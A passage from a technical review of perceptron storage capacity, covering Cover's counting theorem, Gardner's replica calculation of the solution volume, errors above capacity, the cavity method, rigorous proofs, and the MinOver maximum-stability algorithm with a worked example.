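Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, describe the same step in the space of the patterns. The new point can take either label exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points also passes through the new one, because a slight tilt can then put it on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point reduces the dimension of the problem by one.

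With three weights and three patterns, the planes cut space into eight regions, like the three coordinate planes, and all eight labellings are separable. A fourth plane meets the other three in three lines, which divide it into six sectors. It therefore splits six of the eight regions, making 14 in total, so 14 of the 16 possible labellings are separable. For the XOR inputs, the two missing labellings are XOR and its reversal, which both give D the same label as A. Since $D=B+C-A$, labels of +1 for A and −1 for B and C make the sum for D negative. The perceptron trained earlier had these labels, so its output for D had to be −1. The opposite labels force D to be +1.

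To solve the recursion one needs only its starting values. A single pattern can have either label, so $C(1,N)=2$ for $N\ge1$, and without weights there is nothing to count, so $C(P,0)=0$. Applying the recursion again to both terms on the right leaves three terms for $P-1$ patterns, in $N$, $N-1$ and $N-2$ dimensions, with the coefficients 1, 2 and 1. A further round gives 1, 3, 3, 1, and so on through Pascal's triangle, as Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, works out line by line. Eventually only terms with a single pattern remain, each worth 2 as long as at least one dimension is left. The result is

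$$C(P,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The formula is much older than the perceptron. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who later extended it to any number of dimensions. Robert Winder and several others had already used it to count the labellings a threshold unit can produce when Cover derived from it the capacity of two patterns per weight. Cover also showed that the same count applies to any family of surfaces, including curved ones, whose equation is linear in its adjustable coefficients, with $N$ now the number of coefficients. A straight line in the plane has three coefficients and a general conic section has six, so their capacities are 6 and 12 points.

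### The drop at 2N

Dividing the formula by $2^P$ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable. This fraction equals the probability that $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $N$ heads. If $P\le N$, the probability is 1. If $P=2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than $N$ times. By symmetry, the fraction is then $1/2$ for every $N$.

For a perceptron with ten weights, all 1,024 labellings of 10 patterns are separable. With 11 patterns, only two of the 2,048 labellings are not separable. The separable fraction is 0.91 at 15 patterns, 0.5 at 20, 0.15 at 25 and 0.03 at 30. The number of separable labellings keeps growing, to about 33 million at 30 patterns, but by then there are more than a billion labellings in all.

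In a larger perceptron the drop is much steeper:

| Weights $N$ | Separable fraction at load 1.8 | At load 2 | At load 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

The number of heads in $P-1$ tosses typically differs from its mean by about $\sqrt P/2$. At a fixed load other than 2, the gap between the mean and $N$ grows in proportion to $N$, so chance fluctuations matter less as $N$ increases. The width of the drop, measured in load, shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

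Cover also imagined adding random patterns one at a time until no weights can classify them all. The largest number they can classify has the same distribution as the number of tosses of a fair coin needed to get $N$ heads. Its mean is $2N$, as an engineer named Koford had conjectured, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2N}$. A perceptron with 10 weights therefore fails after about 20 patterns, give or take 4 or 5, and one with 1,000 weights after about 2,000, give or take 45.

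Physicists recognised this behaviour from magnets. In a finite sample every property changes smoothly with temperature, and a true jump appears only in the limit of infinite size. Nadler and Fink, in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, applied a standard test for such transitions. For large $N$ the separable fraction is approximately

$$\frac12\left[1+\mathrm{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{2\alpha}}\,(2-\alpha)\right)\right],$$

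and if one plots it against $(\alpha-2)\sqrt N$ instead of $\alpha$, the curves for different sizes fall onto a single curve near the transition. The exact positions of the patterns also have no effect as long as they are in general position, much as most details of a magnet have no effect on its critical exponents.

The resemblance is limited. Near many magnetic transitions, spins influence each other over distances that grow without bound, but a perceptron has no distances between its weights. Korutcheva and Tonchev compared the drop with first-order transitions, such as melting, and found that the load at which it is steepest differs from 2 by about $1/N$, which resembles the shift in a finite sample of matter. Whether a solution exists does change abruptly at capacity, but a perceptron has nothing there like the ice and water that coexist at the melting point, which is partly why they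 regarded the analogy as formal.

Given 100 measurements on each of 150 patients, a perceptron can perfectly separate more than 99.99 per cent of all possible divisions of the patients into two groups, if the measurements are in general position. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, conclude that perfect classification with fewer than $2N$ patterns is not evidence of real structure.

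Storing many random patterns does not settle how the perceptron will label a new one. The recursion implies that either label remains possible for the new pattern in a fraction $C(P,N-1)/C(P,N)$ of the separable labellings. With ten weights, this fraction is 65 per cent after 20 patterns and 39 per cent after 30. Cover warned that the common belief that a large training set fixes the response is misleading when the labels are random.

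### What the count cannot give

Real data often violate general position, in which case the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if the fourth of four patterns in three dimensions is the sum of the first two, 12 labellings are separable instead of 14. Häberle and Bölcskei have counted the separable labellings of data that lie on low-dimensional structures. If all the patterns lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces $N$ in the formula.

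A more serious limitation for physicists is that the count considers only whether a solution exists. It allows the hyperplane to pass arbitrarily close to the points, and the tilting argument depends on this. If every pattern must have a stability of at least some $\kappa>0$, a tilt that accommodates the new pattern may push an old one below $\kappa$. The number of separable labellings then depends on where the points lie, and general position is no longer enough to determine it.

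Counting regions is also not enough when the weights are restricted. If each weight must be +1 or −1, a labelling is possible only if its region contains one of the $2^N$ permitted vectors, and we can't tell which regions do from their number. Xu and colleagues considered perceptrons that may use only a fraction $\rho$ of their $N$ inputs. If those inputs are chosen in advance, Cover's count gives a capacity of $2\rho N$ patterns. Choosing the best inputs for a given set of patterns can increase the capacity, and they used the replica method to find out by how much.

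The count also gives every labelling equal weight. This is wrong for a memory network in which most units are inactive, since most labels are then −1, and for inputs that come in similar pairs, such as two views of one object, which should share a label. Rotondo and colleagues extended Cover's method to such pairs. If a random hyperplane through the origin leaves both members of a pair on the same side with probability $\psi$, the capacity is approximately

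$$\alpha_c=\frac{2}{3-2\psi}$$

pairs per weight. Identical members ($\psi=1$) give the usual 2, and members at right angles ($\psi=\frac12$) give 1. In simulations the formula was accurate to within one per cent with as few as five inputs. So counting can deal with some correlations, but physicists had already found this formula with replicas.

Above capacity, the count shows that perfect classification is practically impossible, but it does not give the smallest number of errors. Cover listed counting the labellings that are separable with a few errors as future work.

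Several of these problems depend on the sizes of the regions as well as their number. Cover and Efron proved that, for suitably symmetric random patterns, the average region occupies a fraction $1/C(P,N)$ of weight space, which is 1/524,288 for 20 patterns and ten weights. But the regions differ greatly in size, so finding the typical size requires a quenched average.

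## Gardner's calculation of the space of solutions

In 1987 Gardner calculated how large the region of solutions typically is for any stability required of the patterns. She published a short account that year, before the two papers of January 1988. Earlier theories of memory networks had started from a learning rule, such as the Hebb rule, and calculated the load at which its couplings fail. Gardner instead calculated what fraction of all possible couplings do the task, regardless of how they are found, and no learning rule can succeed where no such couplings exist.

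### Weights that change and patterns that stay fixed

Gardner's calculation treats the weights as fluctuating variables and the patterns as fixed, reversing the approach in Hopfield's network, where the states of the units fluctuate and the couplings are fixed. *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron* (Györgyi and Reimann, 2000) describes this reversal and compares the single unit to the hydrogen atom. Statistical mechanics normally needs many particles, but here a single unit is enough if it has many weights.

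Gardner's approach also removed the need for an energy function that governs how the network's state changes, because it considers only whether each pattern is a fixed point. According to *Dynamical stability for dense patterns* (2025), theorists have found such functions in only a few cases, with special assumptions about the patterns, the units and the learning rule. Besides the capacity, the approach gives the typical number of networks that make a given number of errors, and how much the networks that store the same patterns resemble one another, as Mézard (1989) notes in *The space of interactions in neural networks*.

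### The Gardner volume

The weight vectors have squared length $N$, so they form a sphere, and every pattern must reach a stability of at least $\kappa$. The Gardner volume is the fraction of the sphere that meets all $P$ requirements:

$$V=\int d\Omega(w)\prod_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta\left(\Delta^\mu-\kappa\right),\qquad \Delta^\mu=\frac{y^\mu}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\xi_i^\mu.$$

Here $d\Omega$ is the uniform measure on the sphere, normalized to 1, and $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise, so failing on a single pattern excludes a weight vector. The length of the weight vector must be fixed when $\kappa$ is positive, because otherwise one could reach any stability by scaling up the weights. At this length the stability of a random pattern has a standard deviation of 1, so requiring $\kappa=1$ means that every weighted sum must have the correct sign and a magnitude of at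 least one standard deviation.

A single pattern leaves half of the sphere if $\kappa=0$, 31 per cent if $\kappa=0.5$ and 16 per cent if $\kappa=1$. The patterns are independent, so the average of $V$ is this fraction raised to the power $P$. That average is positive at every load and does not reveal the capacity. The capacity can instead be found from the average of $\ln V$, which is negative and proportional to $N$ below capacity, with a coefficient that goes to minus infinity at capacity. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the capacity as the load beyond which the volume shrinks faster than exponentially in $N$.

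### From weights to overlaps

Gardner used the replica method to average the logarithm. The $n$-th power of $V$ is the fraction of all sets of $n$ weight vectors in which every member solves the same task. For a given set, the average over patterns is easy to compute because the patterns are independent. It is the probability that one random pattern reaches the required stability for all $n$ vectors, raised to the power $P$.

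Each stability is a sum of many small independent terms, so for a random pattern the $n$ stabilities are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between stabilities $a$ and $b$ is the overlap $q_{ab}$ of the two weight vectors. The probability therefore depends on the weights only through their overlaps. Lucibello and Malatesta note that only the mean and variance of the inputs matter, so ±1 and Gaussian inputs give the same result.

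With two replicas and $\kappa=0$, for example, a random pattern suits both vectors with probability

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin q}{2\pi},$$

which is 1/4 if the vectors are at right angles, 1/3 if their overlap is 1/2, and 1/2 if they coincide. Similar vectors are thus more likely to solve the task together. But they are also rare, because the share of pairs with an overlap near $q$ falls off roughly as $(1-q^2)^{N/2}$. Most of the average comes from pairs that balance these two effects.

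For $n$ replicas, the share of sets with a given table $Q$ of overlaps is roughly $(\det Q)^{N/2}$. Combining this with the probability gives

$$\langle V^n\rangle\approx\int dQ\,\exp\Big\{N\Big[\tfrac12\ln\det Q+\alpha\ln\mathrm{Prob}_Q\big(\Delta^1>\kappa,\dots,\Delta^n>\kappa\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

For large $N$, nearly all of the integral comes from the table of overlaps that makes the square bracket largest. The problem started with $N$ weights and $P$ patterns, and only $n(n-1)/2$ overlaps remain. Coolen's lecture slides *Binary Classification* (2021) derive the same expression line by line, using Fourier integrals instead of the argument about Gaussian variables.

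### One overlap for every pair

No one can let $n$ go to zero in a general table of overlaps, so Gardner assumed replica symmetry, which means that every pair of replicas has the same overlap $q$. The determinant is then

$$\det Q=(1-q)^{n-1}(1-q+nq).$$

The $n$ stabilities also take a simple form. One can write them as

$$\Delta^a=\sqrt{1-q}\;z_a-\sqrt q\;t,$$

where $t$ and all the $z_a$ are independent Gaussian variables of variance 1. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) explains that the shared variable $t$ comes from the randomness of the patterns, while the $z_a$ reflect the differences between weight vectors that solve the same task. Once $t$ is given, the stabilities are independent, and each exceeds $\kappa$ with probability

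$$H\left(\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),\qquad H(x)=\int_x^\infty Dt,\qquad Dt=\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt.$$

The probability for all $n$ is the $n$-th power of this, averaged over $t$. Here $n$ is an ordinary number in a formula and can go to zero. Both terms in the square bracket become proportional to $n$, and the result is

$$\frac1N\langle\ln V\rangle=\min_{q}\left[\frac12\ln(1-q)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\alpha\int Dt\,\ln H\left(\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)\right].$$

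The minimum looks wrong at first, since the calculation began by looking for the largest value of the bracket. But there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of replicas, and this number is negative when $n$ lies between 0 and 1, which turns the maximum over $q$ into a minimum. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $q$ is zero, and this gives the equation

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha\int Dt\left[\frac{G(u)}{H(u)}\right]^2,\qquad u=\frac{\kappa+\sqrt q\,t}{\sqrt{1-q}},$$

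where $G(u)=e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

### What the overlap means as the load rises

The number $q$ entered as a device for averaging, but it describes something real. If one picks two weight vectors at random from the solutions of the same task, their overlap is almost certainly close to $q$. Solving the equation for $\kappa=0$ gives these values:

| Load | Overlap $q$ | Angle between two typical solutions |
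|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 72° |
| 1 | 0.59 | 54° |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 2 | 1 | 0° |

With no patterns, the two vectors are independent points on a high-dimensional sphere, so they are almost exactly at right angles. Each pattern removes the vectors on one side of a plane, and those that remain lean towards a common direction. At low loads, the overlap $q$ is about $0.64\alpha$. As the load approaches capacity, the solutions converge to a single vector.

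A region can be extremely small in volume and still contain very different solutions. At a load of 1, the formula gives $\frac1N\langle\ln V\rangle\approx-0.86$. For a perceptron with 100 weights and 100 patterns, solutions therefore typically occupy a fraction of about $10^{-37}$ of the weight space, yet two random solutions differ by 54 degrees. The average fraction is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, roughly ten million times the typical one.

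### The capacity formula

The capacity is the load at which $q$ reaches 1. In this limit the denominator $\sqrt{1-q}$ goes to zero, so the argument of $H$ becomes very large, with a sign that depends on $t$. If $t<-\kappa$, then $H$ goes to 1 and its logarithm vanishes. If $t>-\kappa$, then $H$ is the tail of a Gaussian and

$$\ln H\approx-\frac{(t+\kappa)^2}{2(1-q)}.$$

The largest terms in the formula for $\ln V$ therefore add up to

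$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\left[1-\alpha\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+\kappa)^2\right].$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ can be zero in this limit only if the square bracket vanishes, so

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

For $\kappa=0$ the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or 1/2, so the capacity is 2. For general $\kappa$ the integral equals $(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,G(\kappa)$, where $\Phi(\kappa)=1-H(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $\kappa$.

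| Required stability $\kappa$ | Capacity $\alpha_c$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 |

Even a small safety margin lowers the capacity considerably. A stability of $\kappa = 0.1$, one tenth of the usual size of a weighted sum, lowers it by about 15 per cent, and a stability of 0.5 lowers it by more than half. When $\kappa$ is large, the capacity is close to $1/(1+\kappa^2)$.

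The value of 2 agrees with Cover's count, which uses neither replicas nor any assumption about overlaps. This is good evidence for the method, but only at $\kappa=0$, because counting regions does not work when a stability is required. *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* (2013) lists what was new in Gardner's work: the capacity for nonzero $\kappa$, the typical volume, and the capacity of memories that make errors.

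### Biased patterns and other volumes

Gardner also calculated the capacity for biased patterns, in which +1 and −1 are not equally frequent. In a memory network, the labels then have the same bias as the inputs. The calculation requires one more order parameter, the sum of the weights divided by $\sqrt N$. Since the inputs have a nonzero mean, this parameter shifts every weighted sum by the same amount and acts as a threshold. A suitable shift makes it easy to give most patterns the more common label, so the weights must be adjusted mainly to fit the exceptions.

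Let $f$ be the fraction of patterns with the rarer label, and $b$ the shift in units of the spread of the weighted sums. For $\kappa=0$ the capacity is

$$\alpha_c=\left[(1-f)\int_{b}^{\infty}Dt\,(t-b)^2+f\int_{-b}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+b)^2\right]^{-1},$$

with $b$ chosen to make the capacity as large as possible. If $f=1/2$, the best shift is zero and the capacity is again 2. It rises to about 3.9 patterns per weight if one label in ten is the rarer one, and to about 19 if one in a hundred is. As $f$ goes to zero the capacity grows without limit.

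Researchers still use Gardner's calculation for new kinds of unit. Benatti and colleagues applied it to a quantum version of the perceptron. With the usual step function, the capacity is still 2. If the output oscillates as the weighted sum grows, the capacity increases with the frequency and has no upper limit. They call this gain a "pseudo quantum advantage" because an ordinary computer could imitate such a unit.

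The calculation is useful only if it measures the right volume. Pastore (2025), in *Comment on "Storage properties of a quantum perceptron"*, criticises a calculation for a unit whose output depends on the square of its weighted sum. That calculation counted the weights for which every square exceeds a threshold. Since a square is never negative, every weight vector qualifies at a threshold of zero and the capacity must be infinite, but the calculation found that it stays finite as the threshold goes to zero. Pastore attributes the finite value to invalid approximations, including an expansion for small $q$ that the calculation applied to every $q$. He also objects that the definition of the volume does not include labels. If half of the patterns must give a square below the threshold, no weights can satisfy them at a threshold of zero, so the capacity is zero.

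### Errors above capacity

Above capacity the volume is zero, but a perceptron may still classify nearly all the patterns. In their 1988 paper, Gardner and Derrida gave each weight vector an energy $E$ equal to the number of patterns whose stability is below $\kappa$. They introduced a temperature $T$ and multiplied each vector's contribution by $e^{-E/T}$. At high temperature errors hardly matter, and as the temperature goes to zero only the vectors with the fewest errors contribute.

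With replica symmetry and $\kappa=0$, the smallest possible fraction of errors is $H(x)$, where $x$ satisfies

$$\alpha\int_0^x Dt\,t^2=1.$$

At a load of 2 this gives an infinite $x$ and no errors. Above that load, the fraction of errors that the best weights make rises slowly, to about 1.6 per cent at a load of 2.5, 3.3 per cent at 3 and 6.2 per cent at 4.

The number $x$ separates the patterns that the best weights correct from those they leave misclassified. If weights fitted to the other patterns alone would give a pattern a stability between $-x$ and 0, a small adjustment raises that stability to zero. A pattern with a stability below $-x$ would need too large an adjustment, so it stays misclassified. The theory therefore predicts a gap in the stabilities between $-x$ and 0.

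According to later work by Györgyi and Reimann, the replica-symmetric solution is unstable above capacity, and so is every solution that breaks the symmetry in a finite number of steps. They proposed that the overlaps take a continuous range of values, as in Parisi's solution of the spin glass. A single overlap is not enough because there are many ways to choose which patterns to misclassify, and two good choices may lead to very different weights. A mixture of those weights may fail on the patterns that either one misclassifies, so it need not be a good choice itself.

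Györgyi (2000), in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem of the McCulloch-Pitts neuron*, found that the correction changes the fraction of errors only slightly, but changes the distributions of overlaps and stabilities considerably. Gardner and Derrida's error rates are therefore a good approximation, but the gap they predict is not reliable. Simulations are difficult because finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for such problems. Györgyi and Reimann's simulation came closer to their theoretical distribution of stabilities than earlier simulations had.

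Theumann and Erichsen (1991), in *Gardner-Derrida neural networks with correlated patterns*, found that when the patterns are correlated, the minimum fraction of errors is much smaller and the replica-symmetric solution remains stable over a wider range.

### The same result without replicas

Shortly after Gardner's death, Mézard derived her results by the cavity method, which he had developed for spin glasses with Parisi and Miguel Virasoro. He wrote the paper as a tribute to her "talent and modesty". Mézard calculates how one very large system, rather than $n$ copies, changes when it grows slightly. For the perceptron, this means adding one pattern and then one weight. Mézard treated the general problem with a temperature, but the idea is easiest to follow for a perceptron that makes no errors.

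Suppose that $P$ patterns have already restricted the weights to a region of solutions, and a new pattern arrives. Different solutions give it different stabilities. Across the region these follow a Gaussian distribution, whose mean $h$ is the stability that the average solution gives the new pattern. Its variance is $1-q$. The mean $h$ itself varies from one new pattern to another, with variance $q$. To store the pattern, one must discard every solution that gives it a stability below $\kappa$. The fraction that survives is

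$$H\left(\frac{\kappa-h}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right),$$

and with $h=-\sqrt q\,t$ this is the function inside the logarithm in Gardner's formula. The average of its logarithm is the rate at which $\ln V$ changes as patterns are added.

This step treats $q$ as known. To find it, Mézard added a new weight. This changes each pattern's stability by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, so only patterns with stability close to $\kappa$ restrict the new weight. The first step gives the number of these patterns, and together they determine the mean and spread of the new weight over the region. Since the new weight is no different from the others, the average square of its mean must equal $q$. This condition determines $q$.

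The cavity method also explains the capacity formula. Near capacity all solutions nearly coincide, so a new pattern has almost the same stability $h$ for all of them. If $h$ is below $\kappa$, the weights must change to raise it by $\kappa-h$. In Gardner's formula, the capacity is the load at which the sum of the squares of these increases over the patterns equals $N$, the squared length of the weight vector.

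Mézard's main purpose was to find out what replica symmetry assumes. In the replica method it is a statement about a table with zero rows and columns, which has no obvious meaning. In the cavity method he identified two assumptions about the solutions:

- The values of different weights, as one moves among the solutions, are only weakly correlated.
- The stabilities of different patterns are also only weakly correlated.

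The variance of a new pattern's stability depends on the correlations between weights, because it contains a contribution from every pair of weights, about $N^2$ in all. If the correlations are weak, these contributions nearly cancel and leave $1-q$. But if the solutions formed several separate clusters, moving from one cluster to another would change many weights together. The new stability would then have a separate bell curve for each cluster, and a single $q$ could not describe them. Mézard also derived equations for the average weights in one sample, and pointed out that more than one solution to these equations would indicate such clusters.

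The cavity derivation was not a proof either, because it assumed that correlations were weak. But it replaced an assumption about a fictitious number of copies with a geometric one that mathematicians could hope to prove.

### Was it mathematics?

Györgyi acknowledges that "quite a few scientists view this method with suspicion", partly because zero copies of a system make no physical sense. The suspicion also has good mathematical reasons behind it. The calculation takes $N$ to infinity before $n$ goes to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order. It also extends a formula from whole numbers $n$ to all numbers, and such an extension is not unique. For example, $\sin(\pi n)$ is zero at every whole number, so adding it to $\langle V^n\rangle$ would leave all the values that one can calculate unchanged. But it would add $\pi$ to the slope at $n=0$, which is the average of $\ln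 V$.

Györgyi defends the method with evidence from simulations. Many confirm replica-symmetric results, fewer support symmetry breaking, and he knew of none that disproved the theory. He adds that theoretical physics often uses methods with shaky foundations, and that successful tests may then prompt mathematicians to supply better foundations. This is a fair argument for using the method, though simulations can check only finite systems and particular parameter values. The assumption of replica symmetry had also failed before, giving a negative entropy in the theory of Hopfield's model.

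Below capacity, the perceptron allows a stronger argument, based on the shape of the region of solutions. Suppose $w^1$ and $w^2$ are two solutions with stabilities of at least $\kappa\ge0$. The weighted sums of the point halfway between them are the averages of theirs, so they are also at least $\kappa$. This point lies inside the sphere, and stretching it back to full length cannot reduce sums that are not negative. It is therefore a solution too, as is every other point on the shortest path between the two. This makes the region convex, so it cannot consist of separate clusters, and the main way in which replica symmetry fails in spin glasses cannot occur here. The argument does not apply if $\kappa$ is negative, because stretching can then push a sum below $\kappa$, or if the weights must be ±1, because the halfway point is then usually not allowed.

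In *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2001; journal publication 2003), Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi used convexity to prove Gardner's formulas for the volume and the capacity at every load and every $\kappa\ge0$. They started from the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a nineteenth-century result in geometry, which implies that if parallel hyperplanes cut a convex body, the sizes of the slices cannot fall and then rise again. The slices may all be equal, as in a cylinder, so Shcherbina and Tirozzi also proved that the sizes have a definite peak if enough of the body's surface is curved. They used this result to show that, for an energy and a region that are both suitably convex, the weight vector varies along any fixed direction by an amount that stays bounded as $N$ grows, although the vector itself has length $\sqrt N$. It follows that the squared correlation between two weights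 is on average at most of order $1/N$. This is the weak correlation that Mézard had assumed. They remark that physicists had long understood it, but nobody had proved it.

With weak correlations established, they could carry out the cavity calculation rigorously, though not directly for the Gardner volume. They first replaced each sharp requirement $\Delta^\mu>\kappa$ with a smooth penalty, then had to show that the result still holds as the penalty becomes sharp. They had expected this last step to be easy, but it was the hardest. Proving that Gardner's formula is an upper bound on the volume was simple, but proving the matching lower bound took much more work.

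Shcherbina and Tirozzi also had to change the quantity that the physicists had averaged. In a finite system there is always a small chance that the patterns contradict each other, for instance if two patterns, each multiplied by its label, are exact opposites. The volume is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the average of the logarithm is also minus infinity, even far below capacity. They therefore replaced any volume smaller than $e^{-MN}$ with that value, where $M$ is a large constant. This makes the average finite, and below capacity its limit is Gardner's formula.

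Michel Talagrand had already shown that $\frac1N\ln V$ takes nearly the same value in almost every sample, and he later gave his own proof of Gardner's formula. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, proved the capacity again within a simpler framework, which uses an inequality of Yehoram Gordon to replace the $P\times N$ random inputs with only $P+N$ Gaussian random numbers. A solution almost certainly exists if the sum of $(t+\kappa)^2$, over those of the $P$ numbers $t$ that exceed $-\kappa$, is smaller than the sum of the squares of the other $N$ numbers. The first sum is close to $P$ times the integral in Gardner's formula and the second is close to $N$, so the condition is that the load is below $\alpha_c(\kappa)$.

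These proofs cover perceptrons that make no errors. *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023) notes how much convexity helped all the rigorous work on Gardner's predictions, but above capacity the set of weights with the fewest errors is generally not convex. When Shcherbina and Tirozzi wrote, mathematicians had treated Gardner and Derrida's problem only for small loads. In 2013, *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* proved that, for a given fraction of errors, Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric formula gives an upper bound on the load, so the best weights make at least as many errors as the formula predicts.

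## Stability, maximum margins and support vector machines

Gardner's formula gives the largest stability possible for random patterns at each load, but not the weights that achieve it. Krauth and Mézard's algorithm finds those weights. Guyon's interest in the algorithm links this work to the support vector machine, a classifier that dominated much of machine learning around 2000.

### Why the worst pattern matters

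Geometrically, the stability of a pattern is its distance from the hyperplane, taken as negative if the pattern lies on the wrong side. The stability of a perceptron is the lowest stability of any of its patterns, known in machine learning as the margin.

Physicists cared about stability because a memory network should recover a pattern from a damaged copy. Testing damaged copies and adjusting the couplings whenever recovery fails could enlarge the set of copies that lead back to the pattern, but in a network of 80 units there are 82,160 ways to get just three units wrong. In *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, Krauth and Mézard (1987) therefore proposed making the stability as large as possible, which they called a "poor man's version" of the problem.

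If no coupling is larger than $1/\sqrt N$ in magnitude, one wrong unit changes a weighted sum by at most $2/\sqrt N$. If every weighted sum also has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least $\kappa$, the network corrects any fewer than $\kappa\sqrt N/2$ wrong units in one step. For 40 random patterns in 80 units, the best couplings under this limit guaranteed recovery from 3.3 wrong units on average.

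This guarantee holds no matter which units are wrong. For random errors, the length of the weight vector matters more than its largest component. If 5 per cent of the inputs are wrong at random, a large perceptron misclassifies a pattern of stability 0.5 about 15 per cent of the time, but a pattern of stability 1 only about 2 per cent of the time. Krauth and Mézard studied both ways of fixing the scale of the weights, while later work mostly fixed the length. Krauth and Mézard also assumed that a network that corrects more errors in one step recovers from more damage over many steps, but left this to be tested in future simulations.

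### Adding the worst pattern

Multiplying a pattern $\xi^\mu$ by its label $y^\mu$ gives the vector $\eta^\mu=y^\mu\xi^\mu$, and the pattern is classified correctly when $w\cdot\eta^\mu>0$. If all inputs are ±1, these vectors have the same length, and the weight vector of maximum stability points along the axis of the narrowest cone that contains them all.

Two older rules give a different axis. The Hebb rule uses the average of the vectors as the axis, which maximises the average stability but may leave some patterns misclassified. The pseudo-inverse rule, which Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus proposed for memory networks in 1985, requires $w\cdot\eta^\mu=1$ for every pattern, so all the vectors lie on the surface of the cone. This rule needs linearly independent patterns, so it cannot store more than $N$ of them.

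Krauth and Mézard's minimum-overlap algorithm, or MinOver, works as follows:

1. Start with $w=0$ and choose a positive target $c$.
2. Find the pattern with the smallest product $w\cdot\eta^\mu$.
3. If this product is at most $c$, add $\eta^\mu/N$ to the weights and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, MinOver keeps updating the weights after the perceptron classifies every pattern correctly, and it always uses the pattern with the smallest overlap. Sigurd Diederich and Manfred Opper had already used a positive target, but their algorithm went through the patterns in turn.

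An example in the plane uses three vectors of length 5, $\eta^1=(3,4)$, $\eta^2=(-3,4)$ and $\eta^3=(5,0)$. The first lies between the other two, so the narrowest cone has its axis halfway between $\eta^2$ and $\eta^3$, in the direction $(1,2)$. The maximum stability is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. All products are zero at the start, and this run begins with $\eta^1$. The run omits the factor $1/N$, which only changes the scale of $c$.

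| Corrections | Vector just added | Weights | Smallest product | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\eta^1$ | (3, 4) | 7 | 1.40 |
| 2 | $\eta^2$ | (0, 8) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $\eta^3$ | (5, 8) | 17 | 1.80 |
| 4 | $\eta^2$ | (2, 12) | 10 | 0.82 |
| 5 | $\eta^3$ | (7, 12) | 27 | 1.94 |
| 21 | $\eta^3$ | (23, 44) | 107 | 2.16 |

Rosenblatt's rule would stop after the first correction, with a stability of 1.40. MinOver overshoots at first, but the overshoots shrink relative to the weights as the weights grow. With $c=100$ it stops after 21 corrections, with a stability within 4 per cent of the maximum.

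The proof that it stops uses the same two bounds as Novikoff's. Let $\kappa_{\max}$ be the maximum stability. Each correction adds at least $\kappa_{\max}/N$ along the best direction, so after $M$ corrections the weights have a length of at least $M\kappa_{\max}/N$. But a correction happens only if $w\cdot\eta^\mu\le c$, so it adds at most $(2c+1)/N$ to the squared length. Both bounds can hold only if

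$$M\le\frac{(2c+1)\,N}{\kappa_{\max}^2}.$$

They also imply that the final stability is at least $\kappa_{\max}/(2+1/c)$, regardless of the order of the corrections. For large $c$, this bound is nearly half the maximum stability.

Choosing the worst pattern closes the remaining gap. The weights $w$ have a part along the best direction and a remainder $K$ at right angles to it. At least one of the patterns at the margin of the best weights must have $K\cdot\eta\le0$, since otherwise tilting those weights slightly towards $K$ would improve them. The worst pattern for $w$ has a product with $w$ no larger than that pattern's, and a product with the best weights no smaller, so its product with $K$ must also be zero or negative. A correction therefore never has a positive component along $K$. The remainder grows at most like $\sqrt c$, while the part along the best direction grows like $c$, so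 the angle between $w$ and the best direction goes to zero as $c$ increases.

The first bound also implies that $\kappa_{\max}$ is at most $N/M$ times the length of the weights. A run therefore gives an upper limit on $\kappa_{\max}$ as well as a lower limit, the stability it reached. In the example, $\kappa_{\max}$ must lie between 2.16 and 2.36.

### Only the patterns at the margin count

MinOver builds its weights entirely out of patterns:

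$$w=\frac1N\sum_\mu x_\mu\,\eta^\mu,$$

where $x_\mu$, the embedding strength, is the number of times the algorithm has added pattern $\mu$. In the example, it adds $\eta^1$ only once, and that contribution becomes negligible as the other two strengths grow. The best weights are proportional to $\eta^2+\eta^3$, the two vectors that lie exactly at the margin.

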